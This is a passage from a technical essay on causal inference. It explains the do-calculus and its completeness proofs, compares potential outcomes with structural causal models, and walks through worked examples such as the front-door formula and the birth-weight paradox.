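In 2022 Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published a proof that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem assumes perfect data, as if from infinitely many patients. Data from one level settle the next if every SCM that produces the same data also implies the same answers to all the questions one level up. They proved that the SCMs for which this happens have measure zero among all SCMs, much as a dart has zero chance of landing exactly on a given line.

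There are exceptions. If surgery never failed, for instance, the range of 7% to 14% would shrink to 13%. "Almost never" also describes the space of possible models, and nobody knows that real mechanisms are drawn at random from that space. But a researcher who relies on an exception has to give a reason to think the case at hand is one, and that reason is itself a causal assumption. Cartwright put this informally in 1989 as "no causes in – no causes out", a slogan that Pearl (2022) still uses in lecture slides.

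The theorem allows us to move up a level if we add assumptions. If the kidney graph is right, we can use it to calculate the 83.3% from the counts. To get a single figure for the recovered patient, we could also assume that open surgery would clear any small stone that the keyhole method would clear. The figure is then 7%. A surgeon might well find this assumption plausible, but even a perfect trial could not confirm it.

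## The do-calculus and what its completeness proofs show

Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they have data on it. If Fisher was right that some gene influences both smoking and lung cancer, but nobody knows which gene, nobody can compare smokers and non-smokers who carry the same version. Pearl's 1995 *Biometrika* paper gave three rules, called the do-calculus, that sometimes let researchers calculate the effect of an intervention anyway. A researcher starts with an expression such as P(cancer | do(smoke)) and rewrites it step by step, hoping to reach a formula that contains only ordinary probabilities.

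### Three rules

The rules concern four separate sets of variables. Y is the outcome, X contains variables set by intervention, W contains variables that are only observed, and Z contains the variables that the rule is about. X and W can be empty. Each rule applies if, after we delete certain arrows from the graph, Y and Z are d-separated given X and W, meaning that X and W block every path between them.

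1. Ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Before checking for d-separation, delete the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Ignoring an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z, but keep the arrows into any member of Z that still influences W once the arrows into X are gone.

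The barometer's needle and the coming storm both depend on air pressure. A forecaster can't use rule 1 to ignore the needle, because the path through air pressure connects it to the storm. We can't use rule 2 to treat pushing the needle as if we had seen it fall, because that path remains when we delete the arrows out of the needle. But deleting the arrow into the needle breaks that path, so by rule 3 pushing the needle doesn't change the chance of a storm.

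The exception in rule 3 matters if, for example, an assistant copies the needle's position into a logbook. A low entry is evidence of a storm if nobody touched the needle, but not if somebody pushed it down, so we can't ignore the push once we have read the logbook. Because the needle influences the logbook, rule 3 keeps the arrow from air pressure to the needle. The path from the needle through air pressure to the storm therefore stays open, and the rule does not apply.

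### Finding the effect of smoking without the gene

Pearl's best-known use of the rules adds a variable, tar in the lungs, to the smoking example. In his graph, smoking causes tar, tar causes cancer, and a hidden gene influences both smoking and cancer. Pearl leaves out two arrows because he assumes that the gene affects tar only through smoking and that smoking causes cancer only through tar.

Nielsen, in *If correlation doesn’t imply causation, then what does?*, goes through the derivation. Let x stand for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer. No rule simplifies P(y | do(x)) directly. Rule 2 fails because the gene connects smoking to cancer, and rule 3 fails because smoking can affect cancer through tar. We can bring in tar by ordinary probability:

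P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)), added up over the values of z

The rules now simplify both terms:

- P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by rule 2. If we delete the arrow out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar is smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar, and the collider at cancer blocks it.
- P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by rule 2 used in reverse. If we delete the arrows into smoking and out of tar, nothing connects tar to cancer.
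- P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by rule 3. If we delete the arrows into smoking and into tar, nothing connects smoking to cancer.

That leaves the effect of tar on cancer. We bring smoking back in, writing x′ because this is a sum over everybody's smoking habits and not the value that we set:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ P(y | do(z), x′) × P(x′ | do(z)), added up over the values of x′

- P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of tar, the only path is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and knowing whether the person smokes blocks it.
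- P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into tar, the only path is tar → cancer ← gene → smoking, and the collider blocks it.

The second half of the derivation is just back-door adjustment, with smoking as the variable to adjust for. Putting everything together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × [Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)]

The gene does not appear in it, so we can calculate the effect without knowing what the gene is or who has it.

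Pearl made up some data to go with the example:

| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Half the people smoke, and 95% of smokers have tar compared with 5% of non-smokers. Overall, 85.25% of smokers get cancer and only 9.75% of non-smokers do. To apply the formula, we first work out the effect of tar:

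P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

We then weight these by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50% = 45.25%

P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.75%

In this imaginary world, smoking prevents cancer. Tar lowers the cancer rate by 5 points among both smokers and non-smokers, and the gene causes the large difference between the two groups.

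The answer depends heavily on the two missing arrows. If there is no gene, and smoking causes cancer both through tar and in some other way, then by the same table smoking raises the risk from 9.75% to 85.25%. If there is a gene and also another route from smoking to cancer, the table gives no single answer. Half the people smoke, and 85.25% of them get cancer, but the table doesn't limit how many of the other half would get cancer if they took up smoking, so the rate under do(smoke) could be anywhere from about 43% to 93%.

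### When the data cannot give an answer

A causal effect P(y | do(x)) is identifiable if the graph and the probabilities of the observed variables determine it uniquely, meaning that any two models that share both also give the same P(y | do(x)). If researchers have recorded every variable in the graph, the truncated factorization identifies every effect. Hidden common causes can make an effect unidentifiable.

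We can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that fit the same graph and the same observations but disagree about the effect. Suppose somebody tosses a coin out of sight, and X always shows the result. In one model Y copies X, and in the other Y copies the coin. Both models fit a graph with arrows from the coin to X and Y and from X to Y, since an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. In both, X and Y are heads together half the time and tails together half the time. But if we set X to heads regardless of the coin, Y is always heads in the first model and heads only half the time in the second.

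Most of the theory assumes positivity, meaning that every combination of observed values has some chance of occurring. This example violates that assumption because X and Y never differ. Making Y copy wrongly 10% of the time fixes this. The two models still produce identical data, with X and Y matching in 90% of cases, but setting X to heads now makes Y heads 90% of the time in one model and 50% in the other.

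Positivity matters because without it, some rates in the formulas might be undefined. If every smoker had tar, the front-door formula would still include the cancer rate among smokers without tar, but there would be no such people.

### The 2006 proofs

Nielsen found the front-door derivation easy enough to follow but couldn't "see through" it. The rules give no reason for bringing in tar first and smoking second, and they don't show whether another sequence would have worked. A researcher who gets stuck can't tell whether the effect is unidentifiable or the right sequence of steps is just hard to find. Pearl conjectured that the rules were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect, but an algorithm in his 2000 book turned out to miss some.

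Huang and Valtorta proved the conjecture in 2006 in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently the same year in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. Each pair built on earlier work by Jin Tian and Pearl, found an algorithm that succeeds for every identifiable effect, and then translated its steps into the three rules.

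The algorithm begins by sorting the observed variables into confounded components. Two variables belong to the same component if a hidden common cause links them, or if a chain of such links does. In the tar example, smoking and cancer form one component because of the gene, and tar is a component by itself. The probability of the data then splits into one factor per component:

P(x, z, y) = P(z | do(x, y)) × P(x, y | do(z))

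Each factor is the distribution of one component when we set every variable outside it. We can always calculate these factors from the data. Here the first is P(z | x) and the second is P(x) × P(y | x, z).

To find the effect of smoking, we remove smoking from the graph and look at what is left. Tar and cancer are now in separate components, because the gene no longer links two variables. So we need one factor for tar, which we already have, and one for cancer alone. To get the factor for cancer, the algorithm goes back to the component that contained it and repeats the following steps:

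1. Drop every variable that does not influence the target within the component, by summing over its values.
2. If only the target is left, stop and return the answer. If step 1 removed nothing, report failure.
3. Otherwise, split what is left into confounded components, keep the one that contains the target, and start again.

Smoking influences cancer only through tar, which is outside the component, so step 1 drops smoking. The factor for cancer is therefore the sum over x′ of P(x′) × P(y | x′, z). Multiplying this factor by P(z | x) and summing over z gives the front-door formula, without anyone having to guess which variable to bring in.

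If we add an arrow directly from smoking to cancer, smoking influences cancer within the component, so step 1 removes nothing and the algorithm fails. This failure confirms Nielsen's suspicion that the rules would be no use for this graph.

Huang and Valtorta showed that, apart from ordinary probability, the algorithm uses only two operations, and that both follow from the rules. Dropping a variable relies on rule 3, because setting a variable that does not influence the others makes no difference to them. Splitting into components relies on rules 2 and 3. So any formula the algorithm returns can also be derived with the rules.

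Rule 1 is unnecessary, because whenever it applies, we can use rule 2 to turn the observation into an intervention and then rule 3 to drop the intervention. In *Judea Pearl on correlation, causation and the psychology of Simpson's paradox* (2012), Pearl told Nielsen that the rules were independent of one another, but corrected this after Ilya Shpitser pointed out Huang and Valtorta's proof that they are not.

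It remains to show that the algorithm fails only when every other method would fail too. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, explain this with a structure they call a hedge. A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes link the variables in each group, and the arrows in both groups lead to the same final variables, which are the outcome or influence it. Only the larger group includes a variable that we want to set. In the coin example, the larger group is X and Y, and the smaller is Y alone.

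For any hedge, Shpitser and Pearl can build two models that agree on the data and disagree on the effect. In the coin example, let Y be 1 if X differs from the coin and 0 if they match. X always matches the coin, so Y is always 0, as it would be in a second model where Y is 0 no matter what. But if we set X without regard to the coin, it will differ from the coin half the time, so Y will be 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second. In larger hedges, each variable is similarly set to 1 or 0 depending on whether the number of 1s among its causes is odd or even. The algorithm fails only when it finds a hedge, so its failure proves that the effect isn't identifiable.

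In a second 2006 paper, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to effects among people with a particular observed characteristic, such as a test result. A doctor who chooses each treatment after seeing the latest tests needs to know effects of this kind. Their method uses rule 2 to turn as many of the observations as possible into interventions, then applies the original algorithm. Conditioning on an extra observation can make an effect easier or harder to identify. If Z is the only thing that affects Y, and we can't identify the effect of X on Z, then we can't identify the effect of X on Y either. But once we have observed Z, setting X makes no further difference to Y, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | z).

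Later researchers also allowed data from experiments, as long as each experiment sets or records every variable. The rules are complete for these problems too, although some of the proofs needed repair. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) replaced two earlier proofs whose pairs of models violated positivity.

### A correct graph and exact probabilities

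Completeness means that if the algorithm fails on one of these problems, no other method can identify the effect from the graph and data alone. The researcher then has to measure something else, run an experiment or assume more. Nobody had proved the do-calculus complete for these problems before 2006.

But Pearl's statement of the result to Nielsen includes the condition "given that the graph is correct". If tar were a harmless side effect of smoking and something else in the smoke caused cancer, the rules would still derive the front-door formula from the tar graph, but the answer would be wrong. No one could detect the mistake from the table, because the tar graph is consistent with any numbers the table might contain.

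The theorems also assume that we know the probabilities exactly. Only 2.5% of the people in Pearl's example smoke but have no tar, so a survey of 1,000 people would include about 25 of them. Their cancer rate nevertheless gets half the weight in the estimate for people without tar. Smoking's estimated effect is a reduction of 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points by the usual approximation. The survey would therefore give only weak evidence that the effect exists, even though the effect is identifiable.

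The rules of the do-calculus determine which statements about interventions follow from which others. They take the arrows and the do-operator as given, so the completeness proofs don't explain what a cause is. Someone could apply all three rules correctly without knowing what it means to set a variable from outside.

### Knowing more than the graph

The proofs apply when researchers know only the graph and place no restriction on the functions behind it. Researchers with other knowledge may be able to identify more causal effects. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) studies cases in which an arrow matters only in some circumstances.

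Suppose a hospital tests patients' infections for a mutation that makes an antibiotic useless. If the mutation is absent, the hospital decides by lottery who gets the drug. If it is present, doctors prescribe the drug to whoever looks sickest, and nobody records how sick the patients looked. In an ordinary graph, sickness influences both the prescription and recovery, and the drug influences recovery. This graph has the same structure as the one in the coin example, so the algorithm fails.

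Yet the effect is easy to calculate. Without the mutation, the lottery removes the confounding, and with it, the drug has no effect to confound:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = P(recovery | drug, no mutation) × P(no mutation) + P(recovery | mutation) × P(mutation)

If 80% of infections lack the resistance mutation, 90% of patients with these infections recover with the drug, and 50% of patients with resistant infections recover, then the overall recovery rate with the drug is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The do-calculus does not yield this result because the graph shows that an arrow exists but not when it is active.

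Tikka and colleagues extended the calculus to use context-specific facts, but these facts make it harder to decide whether an effect is identifiable. For ordinary graphs, the time a computer needs to decide this grows manageably with the size of the graph. With context-specific facts, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. In *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables*, Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues (2021) reported that the general task still had no provably complete algorithm. They gave one for the case in which the context depends only on recorded variables that have no causes in the graph.

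### Three surveys and a missing rule

The rules can also fall short when researchers know only the graph, if their data come in pieces. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) point out in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that completeness had no general definition. Researchers had proved it one problem at a time, by finding a complete algorithm and translating it into the rules. This approach can't settle whether the rules are complete for a problem that has no known complete algorithm.

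On their definition, the do-calculus is complete for a type of problem if it can derive every identifiable effect in problems of that type. Deriving an effect means using a sequence of the three rules and ordinary probability operations to turn it into a formula that uses only the available data. They confirm that the earlier completeness results hold under this definition, but prove that the rules are incomplete when the data can be any collection of distributions, each covering only some of the variables.

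Their counterexample has one hidden variable and four observed ones. To make it concrete, suppose a gene influences whether people smoke and whether they drink coffee, smoking causes coughing, and coffee causes insomnia:

cough ← smoking ← gene → coffee → insomnia

One survey recorded smoking and coffee, another recorded smoking and insomnia, and a third recorded coffee and coughing. How many people have both a cough and insomnia?

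Suppose each trait occurs in half the population. The correlation is 0.2 between smoking and coffee, 0.1 between smoking and insomnia, and 0.1 between coffee and coughing. As in Wright's tracing rule, correlations multiply along the path, so the links from smoking to coughing and from coffee to insomnia must each be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The correlation between coughing and insomnia is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 26.25% of people have both.

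We got this by multiplying the two correlations of 0.1 and dividing by 0.2. If smoking and coffee were unrelated, all three correlations would be zero, and the same calculation would give 0/0. The answer would still be fixed, because coughing and insomnia would then be unrelated too, and 25% of people would have both.

Kivva and colleagues prove that the surveys determine the answer for variables with any number of values. Let C be the table of probabilities for smoking and coffee. Let b list the unknown chances of a cough at each level of smoking, and a the unknown chances of insomnia at each level of coffee drinking. The surveys give C, d = Cᵀb and e = Ca, and we want eᵀb. Many lists b may satisfy d = Cᵀb, but all give the same answer because eᵀb = aᵀCᵀb = aᵀd.

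The rules can't produce this answer. Each step in a derivation either replaces one probability with another or adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides. The result must therefore be one polynomial in the survey probabilities divided by another, and it has to work for every population that fits the graph. Kivva and colleagues show that any such fraction that gives the right answer when smoking and coffee are correlated has a denominator of zero when all three correlations are zero. It therefore fails for some populations in which the answer is well defined.

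The question about coughs and insomnia doesn't involve an intervention, so the three causal rules don't seem to be at fault. The calculus lacks a way to solve simultaneous equations and to treat exceptional cases separately. With yes-or-no variables, a person could check whether smoking and coffee are correlated and choose the calculation accordingly. But nobody has found a complete method for arbitrary collections of surveys and experiments, and Kivva and colleagues expect that one will need more than rules for rewriting formulas.

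## How potential outcomes and structural models are equivalent

By the 1990s, Rubin's potential outcomes and Pearl's structural causal models (SCMs) could both formally describe what would happen under an intervention. Pearl has claimed that the two are interchangeable, so that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". Markus (2021), in *Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals*, objects that this view "builds the limitations of SCM into the resulting comparison" and filters out whatever in Rubin's theory does not translate easily.

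Both could be partly right, because a list of potential outcomes can contain almost any values. Neyman, for example, could have written any yield on any ball in his urns. But an SCM produces all its outcomes from one set of functions, so those outcomes must satisfy certain constraints.

### Three rules for potential outcomes

Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

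| | Takes the drug if we set "drug" to yes | Takes the drug if we set "drug" to no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No |
| Bob | No | No |

Bob breaks this rule, perhaps by hiding the pill. Researchers usually deal with patients like Bob by using separate variables for being assigned the drug and taking it. The rule then holds for Bob too when they set the assignment.

Composition means that if a variable would have had some value anyway, setting it to that value changes nothing else.

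| | Takes the drug if left alone | Recovers if left alone | Recovers if we set "drug" to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | Yes | Yes | No |

Dan breaks this rule. The consistency assumption, which connects potential outcomes to data, is the special case of composition where nobody has intervened on any other variable.

Reversibility is about variables that might influence each other. Suppose setting Y to y would give Z the value z, and setting Z to z would give Y the value y. The rule then implies that Y and Z have those values when we set neither of them. Here the units are pairs of friends deciding whether to go to a party:

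| | If we make one friend go, does the other go? | If nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Yes, whichever friend we choose | Both go |
| Second pair | Yes, whichever friend we choose | Both stay at home |

The second pair of friends violates reversibility, but such pairs surely exist. Each friend goes only if the other does, so the equations A = B and B = A have two solutions, and the friends have settled on staying home. An SCM is certain to satisfy reversibility only if its equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. Some models with feedback meet this condition, such as the equations X = Y and Y = −X, whose only solution is X = Y = 0.

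*An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl, 1998) proved that effectiveness and composition are complete for models without feedback, meaning that any statement about counterfactuals that holds in all such models follows from these two rules and ordinary logic. Both rules also hold in the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, but reversibility does not. In Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its condition is met.

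Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, found that this proof applied only when the causal order of the variables was known in advance. Its formal language also lacked "or" and "not", which some of the axioms needed. Halpern gave complete axioms for all models without feedback, including a rule against circles of influence. He also gave complete axioms for models with feedback and unique solutions, with reversibility in place of that rule. Another set of axioms covers equations with several solutions or none. Such equations can describe supply and demand, or populations of rabbits and wolves, with each solution representing an equilibrium.

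The reversibility rule still contained an error, which Halpern corrected in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011). The rule must require Y and Z to be different variables. If they were the same, effectiveness would guarantee both of the rule's conditions, and the rule would imply that Y already had whatever value anyone chose to give it.

### When an SCM can reproduce the list

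An SCM represents a potential-outcome model if it gives the same probabilities for every outcome the model defines. A potential-outcome model may define only a few outcomes. A model of a drug trial, for instance, can leave out which drug a patient would have taken if somebody had prevented their recovery. A full model defines every variable under every possible intervention. Assuming the effectiveness rule holds, Ibeling and Icard proved that an SCM can represent a potential-outcome model exactly when we can extend that model to a full one that satisfies composition and reversibility.

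The outcomes already on the list can obey both rules and still have no such extension. One example comes from a well-known method in economics. Suppose a lottery assigns people to a treatment, but not everybody complies. In the 1990s Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin showed how to estimate the treatment's average effect on the people who comply, by dividing the lottery's average effect on the outcome by its effect on the share of people who take the treatment. The method is usually said to require that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and that the lottery affects the outcome only through the treatment.

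Ibeling and Icard built a model that meets both conditions but in which the method gives the wrong answer. In one version, everybody complies and the calculation gives an effect of 0.5, but the true average effect is 0.75. The difference comes from the quarter of patients who recover if we give them the drug, but not if we also assign them to a group, whichever group it is. Each of these patients must already be in one group or the other, and by composition, assigning them to that group should make no difference. The model avoids a contradiction only because it doesn't define which group a patient would be in if we gave them the drug, and composition fails once we fill that in.

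Angrist and colleagues had ruled out such patients through their notation, without stating the assumption. Ibeling and Icard think much of the potential-outcome literature relies on composition in the same way. If so, Pearl's claim describes what researchers do more accurately than what Rubin's definitions strictly require.

### Putting back the missing detail

Another of Ibeling and Icard's examples, retold here with drug doses, violates both composition and reversibility. A patient takes a low dose of a drug and recovers. A high dose would have prevented recovery. If something else had prevented recovery, the patient would still have taken the low dose. An SCM can represent this with one equation that sets the dose to low and another that makes the patient recover at the low dose but not at the high one.

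Now suppose the records don't distinguish between the doses:

| | Takes the drug | Recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Yes | Yes |
| Made to take the drug | Yes | No |
| Prevented from recovering | Yes | No |

Composition fails because making the patient take the drug changes the outcome, even though they were already taking it. Making them take the drug prevents recovery, and preventing recovery leaves them on the drug, so reversibility implies that they would not have recovered without intervention. Reversibility fails because they did recover. Both problems disappear when we distinguish the low dose the patient took from the high dose the intervention imposed.

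The second row of the merged table is well defined only because the original model did not include an intervention that imposes the low dose. If it had, no single entry would have been correct.

Ibeling and Icard proved that every violation has an explanation of this general kind, because any potential-outcome model is an abstraction, or coarser description, of some model that an SCM can represent. This is reassuring for Pearl's side, but less impressive given the proof, which gives every variable a separate copy for each intervention and leaves each copy blank except under its own intervention. This construction works for any list of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't show that a real detail such as dose is behind a particular violation, and researchers still have to look for one.

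### Two analysts and one set of data

The possibility of translating between two formalisms doesn't guarantee that two particular models agree. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, imagines two analysts who are checking whether a hiring process treats men and women fairly. With numbers added, the true equations could be:

Experience = 2 × Male + Merit

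Score = Experience + 1 × Male + Luck

The variable Male is 1 for men and 0 for women. One analyst uses the SCM and changes a candidate's gender from female to male, which raises experience by 2 and the score by 3. The other starts from potential outcomes and assumes they are unrelated to gender among candidates with the same experience. This analyst therefore compares men and women with equal experience and gets an effect of 1.

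The total effect of gender is 3, and its direct effect, with experience held fixed, is 1. A company that cares only about how it treats two equally experienced candidates needs the direct effect. If it also wants to correct for women having had fewer chances to gain experience, it needs the total effect. An SCM can provide either, since we can set gender alone or set gender and experience together. The equivalence theorem does not justify writing both effects in the same notation.

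De Lara stresses that defining potential outcomes as the results of interventions in the true SCM is a choice that no theorem requires. The second analyst's assumption would be false under that definition, because a woman and a man with equal experience differ in merit. In a typical clinical trial the problem doesn't arise, because the treatment can't affect characteristics that doctors recorded beforehand. If there is also no hidden confounder, the two models give the same distribution of outcomes under each treatment. They can still imply different effects for individuals, since a treatment that helps everybody can have the same average effect as one that harms some people.

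### Graphs of a single world

In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced single-world intervention graphs, which combine the two notations. To draw one, we split the treatment in a causal graph into two halves. One half is the treatment the patient would have received without us, and it keeps the arrows coming in. The other half is the value that we impose, and it keeps the arrows going out. We then relabel everything that the imposed value influences as a potential outcome. For the kidney stones, this gives:

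treatment ← size → success(surgery) ← surgery

Here, "treatment" means the treatment the doctors chose, and success(surgery) is the result the patient would have if we imposed surgery. The only path between them runs through stone size, so by d-separation they are independent given size. Rubin's method of comparing similar patients assumes this independence, which researchers can now derive from a graph instead of judging it directly.

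Each graph covers one intervention, so it does not relate a patient's outcome under surgery to the same patient's outcome under the keyhole method. Such comparisons can depend on assumptions that no experiment could test, so Richardson and Robins were cautious about them.

In the version of the kidney data where the operation affects blood pressure, we can ask how many patients would recover after the keyhole method if their blood pressure were what it would have been after surgery. Suppose half would have normal blood pressure after surgery and half would have high. Suppose also that with the keyhole method, half would recover if we held blood pressure at normal, and half if we held it high. If the patients who would have normal pressure after surgery are exactly those who need normal pressure to recover, and the rest need high pressure, everybody recovers. If they are instead exactly those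 who need high pressure, and the rest need normal pressure, nobody recovers. These two populations can give identical results in every experiment, because we can't observe the same patient both after surgery and after having the keyhole method instead.

An SCM with independent background factors gives an answer of 50%, because whatever determines a patient's blood pressure after surgery is then unrelated to whatever determines recovery after the keyhole method. This independence is a natural assumption if separate mechanisms produce the two outcomes, but critics reply that a scientific assumption should be testable. Robins's weaker model makes no assumption about incompatible worlds, so the answer in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, worked out which counterfactuals have probabilities that experiments can determine,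 so researchers can at least tell when they are relying on further assumptions.

### Imbens, Pearl and Dawid

People who accept the equivalence can still disagree about which framework to use. Imbens argued in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2020 that graphs are good for setting out assumptions in problems with many variables, but that most empirical work in economics is closer in spirit to Rubin's potential outcomes framework. Economists often study a few variables and rely on assumptions such as nobody doing the opposite of what a lottery assigns them to do. Imbens also thinks Rubin's framework offers more practical guidance on carrying out a study.

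Ibeling and Icard's results support Imbens's point about the lottery. No graph with an arrow from assignment to treatment can express the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned. But statements about individual units can't by themselves express the independence assumptions in a graph. Ibeling and Icard translated graphs into algebraic rules about potential outcomes, but they proved the rules complete only for some patterns of hidden common causes and left the general case open.

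Pearl has long replied, in De Lara's summary, that people can't easily judge whether a set of potential outcomes is independent of a treatment, but they know things like "stone size affects the doctor's choice", and a graph lets them derive the independence from that knowledge. An SCM contains functions as well as a graph, so it can also include Imbens's kind of assumption, such as the surgeon's belief that open surgery would clear any stone the keyhole method would. Each argument seems right for the problems its proponents favour. Few people could see without a graph that adjusting for body weight might create a bias, but a graph is hardly needed for a lottery with one treatment and one outcome.

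Philip Dawid, the editor who had published Pearl's 1995 paper, prefers not to use potential outcomes or structural functions. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he compares causal inference, with its many rival foundations, to probability theory in its confused state before Andrei Kolmogorov gave it axioms. In his approach, set out most fully in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the purpose of causal inference is to help somebody decide what to do.

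The approach adds one variable, F, which records whether the treatment was left alone or set to a particular value. Causal assumptions then become ordinary conditional independences. For the kidney stones, there are two:

- Stone size is independent of F.
- Success is independent of F, given size and treatment.

So imposing an operation changes neither the mix of stone sizes nor the success rate for each size and operation. The usual adjustment formula follows, without reference to what would have happened to a patient under the other operation.

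Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agrees that Dawid's approach can do everything the do-calculus does, but objects that it can't answer any questions about individuals, such as whether a patient who recovered after surgery would have recovered anyway. He also argues that Dawid can't avoid causal arrows. Records of air pressure and a barometer's needle look the same whichever one causes the other, but the pressure is independent of F, the variable for pushing the needle, only if the pressure moves the needle. We therefore have to know the direction of the arrow before we can write down the independence. Pearl had used the same kind of variable in 1993 but dropped it as redundant. He says that after 37 years with Dawid's notation, he still can't look at a set of these equations and be sure he hasn't left out a symbol.

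The argument about arrows shows that Dawid's independences have causal content that data alone can't supply. But so do Pearl's arrows, so they aren't a better foundation, though they may be easier to think with. Losing the questions about individuals matters to a court deciding whether a drug harmed someone, but not to a doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient. The approaches may also be closer than this exchange suggests. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), Richardson and Robins restated Dawid's theory in a form that matches their single-world graphs.

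### How much the agreement proves

In the 1930s several mathematicians defined "computable" in very different ways, and finding that the definitions agreed helped to persuade people that they captured the concept. The agreement between potential outcomes and SCMs is weaker evidence that they capture causation, because the two traditions were not independent. Robins was working with potential outcomes when he derived his version of the truncated factorization. Pearl defined counterfactuals in SCMs to serve as Rubin's potential outcomes, and Galles and Pearl found their rules by studying SCMs. Reversibility seems never to have come up in the potential-outcome literature.

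Some of the agreement was independent, however. The statistician Paul Holland had stated a version of composition for potential outcomes in 1986, twelve years before Galles and Pearl's paper. Neyman was thinking about plots of land and Haavelmo about government spending, and both defined an effect by what would happen if somebody set a variable. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the theories describe the effects of interventions correctly, and this is the part of them that Dawid keeps.

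The evidence is much weaker for counterfactuals about individuals, where the theories differ most and experiments help least. Even the link between counterfactuals and interventions is open to question. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) gives axioms for counterfactual probabilities without mentioning interventions, and treats the two as separate concepts instead of as steps on Pearl's ladder.

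## Use across the sciences, and checks against experiments

Potential outcomes and structural causal models could agree perfectly and still give scientists wrong answers. Scientists can check them by calculating an effect from observational data and comparing the answer with a randomized experiment on the same question. This is more informative than counting how many scientists use them, because popularity is poor evidence of correctness. Many economists adopted Granger's test, for example, although it can count a barometer as a cause of wind.

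### Smoking and small babies

A well-known use of causal graphs in epidemiology is to explain the birth-weight paradox. Among American babies born in 1991, those whose mothers smoked were more likely to be underweight and more likely to die in infancy. But among underweight babies, smokers' babies died at 0.79 times the rate of nonsmokers' babies. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces the finding to the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and adds that the pattern reverses above about 3,000 grams. One theory was that smoking benefits small babies.

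Some made-up numbers show how the paradox could arise even if smoking harmed every kind of baby. Suppose there are 10,000 babies in each group:

| | Non-smokers' babies | Smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with a birth defect | 40 of 200 die (20%) | 44 of 200 die (22%) |
| Small, without a defect | 3 of 300 die (1%) | 16 of 800 die (2%) |
| Normal weight | 19 of 9,500 die (0.2%) | 36 of 9,000 die (0.4%) |

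Smokers' babies do worse in every row. But if nobody recorded the defects, we would see only that 6% of smokers' small babies die (60 of 1,000), compared with 8.6% of non-smokers' small babies (43 of 500).

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a defence of causal graphs against their critics, quotes an explanation by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If a smoker's baby is small, smoking is probably the reason. If a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be some other reason, and it may be a more dangerous one, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. On a graph, the relevant path is:

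smoking → low weight ← birth defect → death

Low birth weight is a collider on this path, so looking only at low-weight babies makes smoking and birth defects correlated when they otherwise wouldn't be.

The graph doesn't prove that this is what happened in 1991, because the other causes of low weight would have to be common and deadly enough to produce the reversal, just as Fisher's smoking gene would have had to be strong enough. A rival explanation relies on comparing deaths with all the fetuses still in the womb at a given stage of pregnancy, not just the babies born then. Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, or mothers with and without high blood pressure. VanderWeele's explanation could cover these too, if being a twin is a less dangerous cause of low weight than most others.

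The choice between these explanations matters little for a woman deciding whether to smoke during pregnancy. Birth weight is a descendant of smoking, so the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. In the made-up example, the overall comparison correctly shows more deaths among smokers' babies, 96 against 62.

### What published graphs leave out

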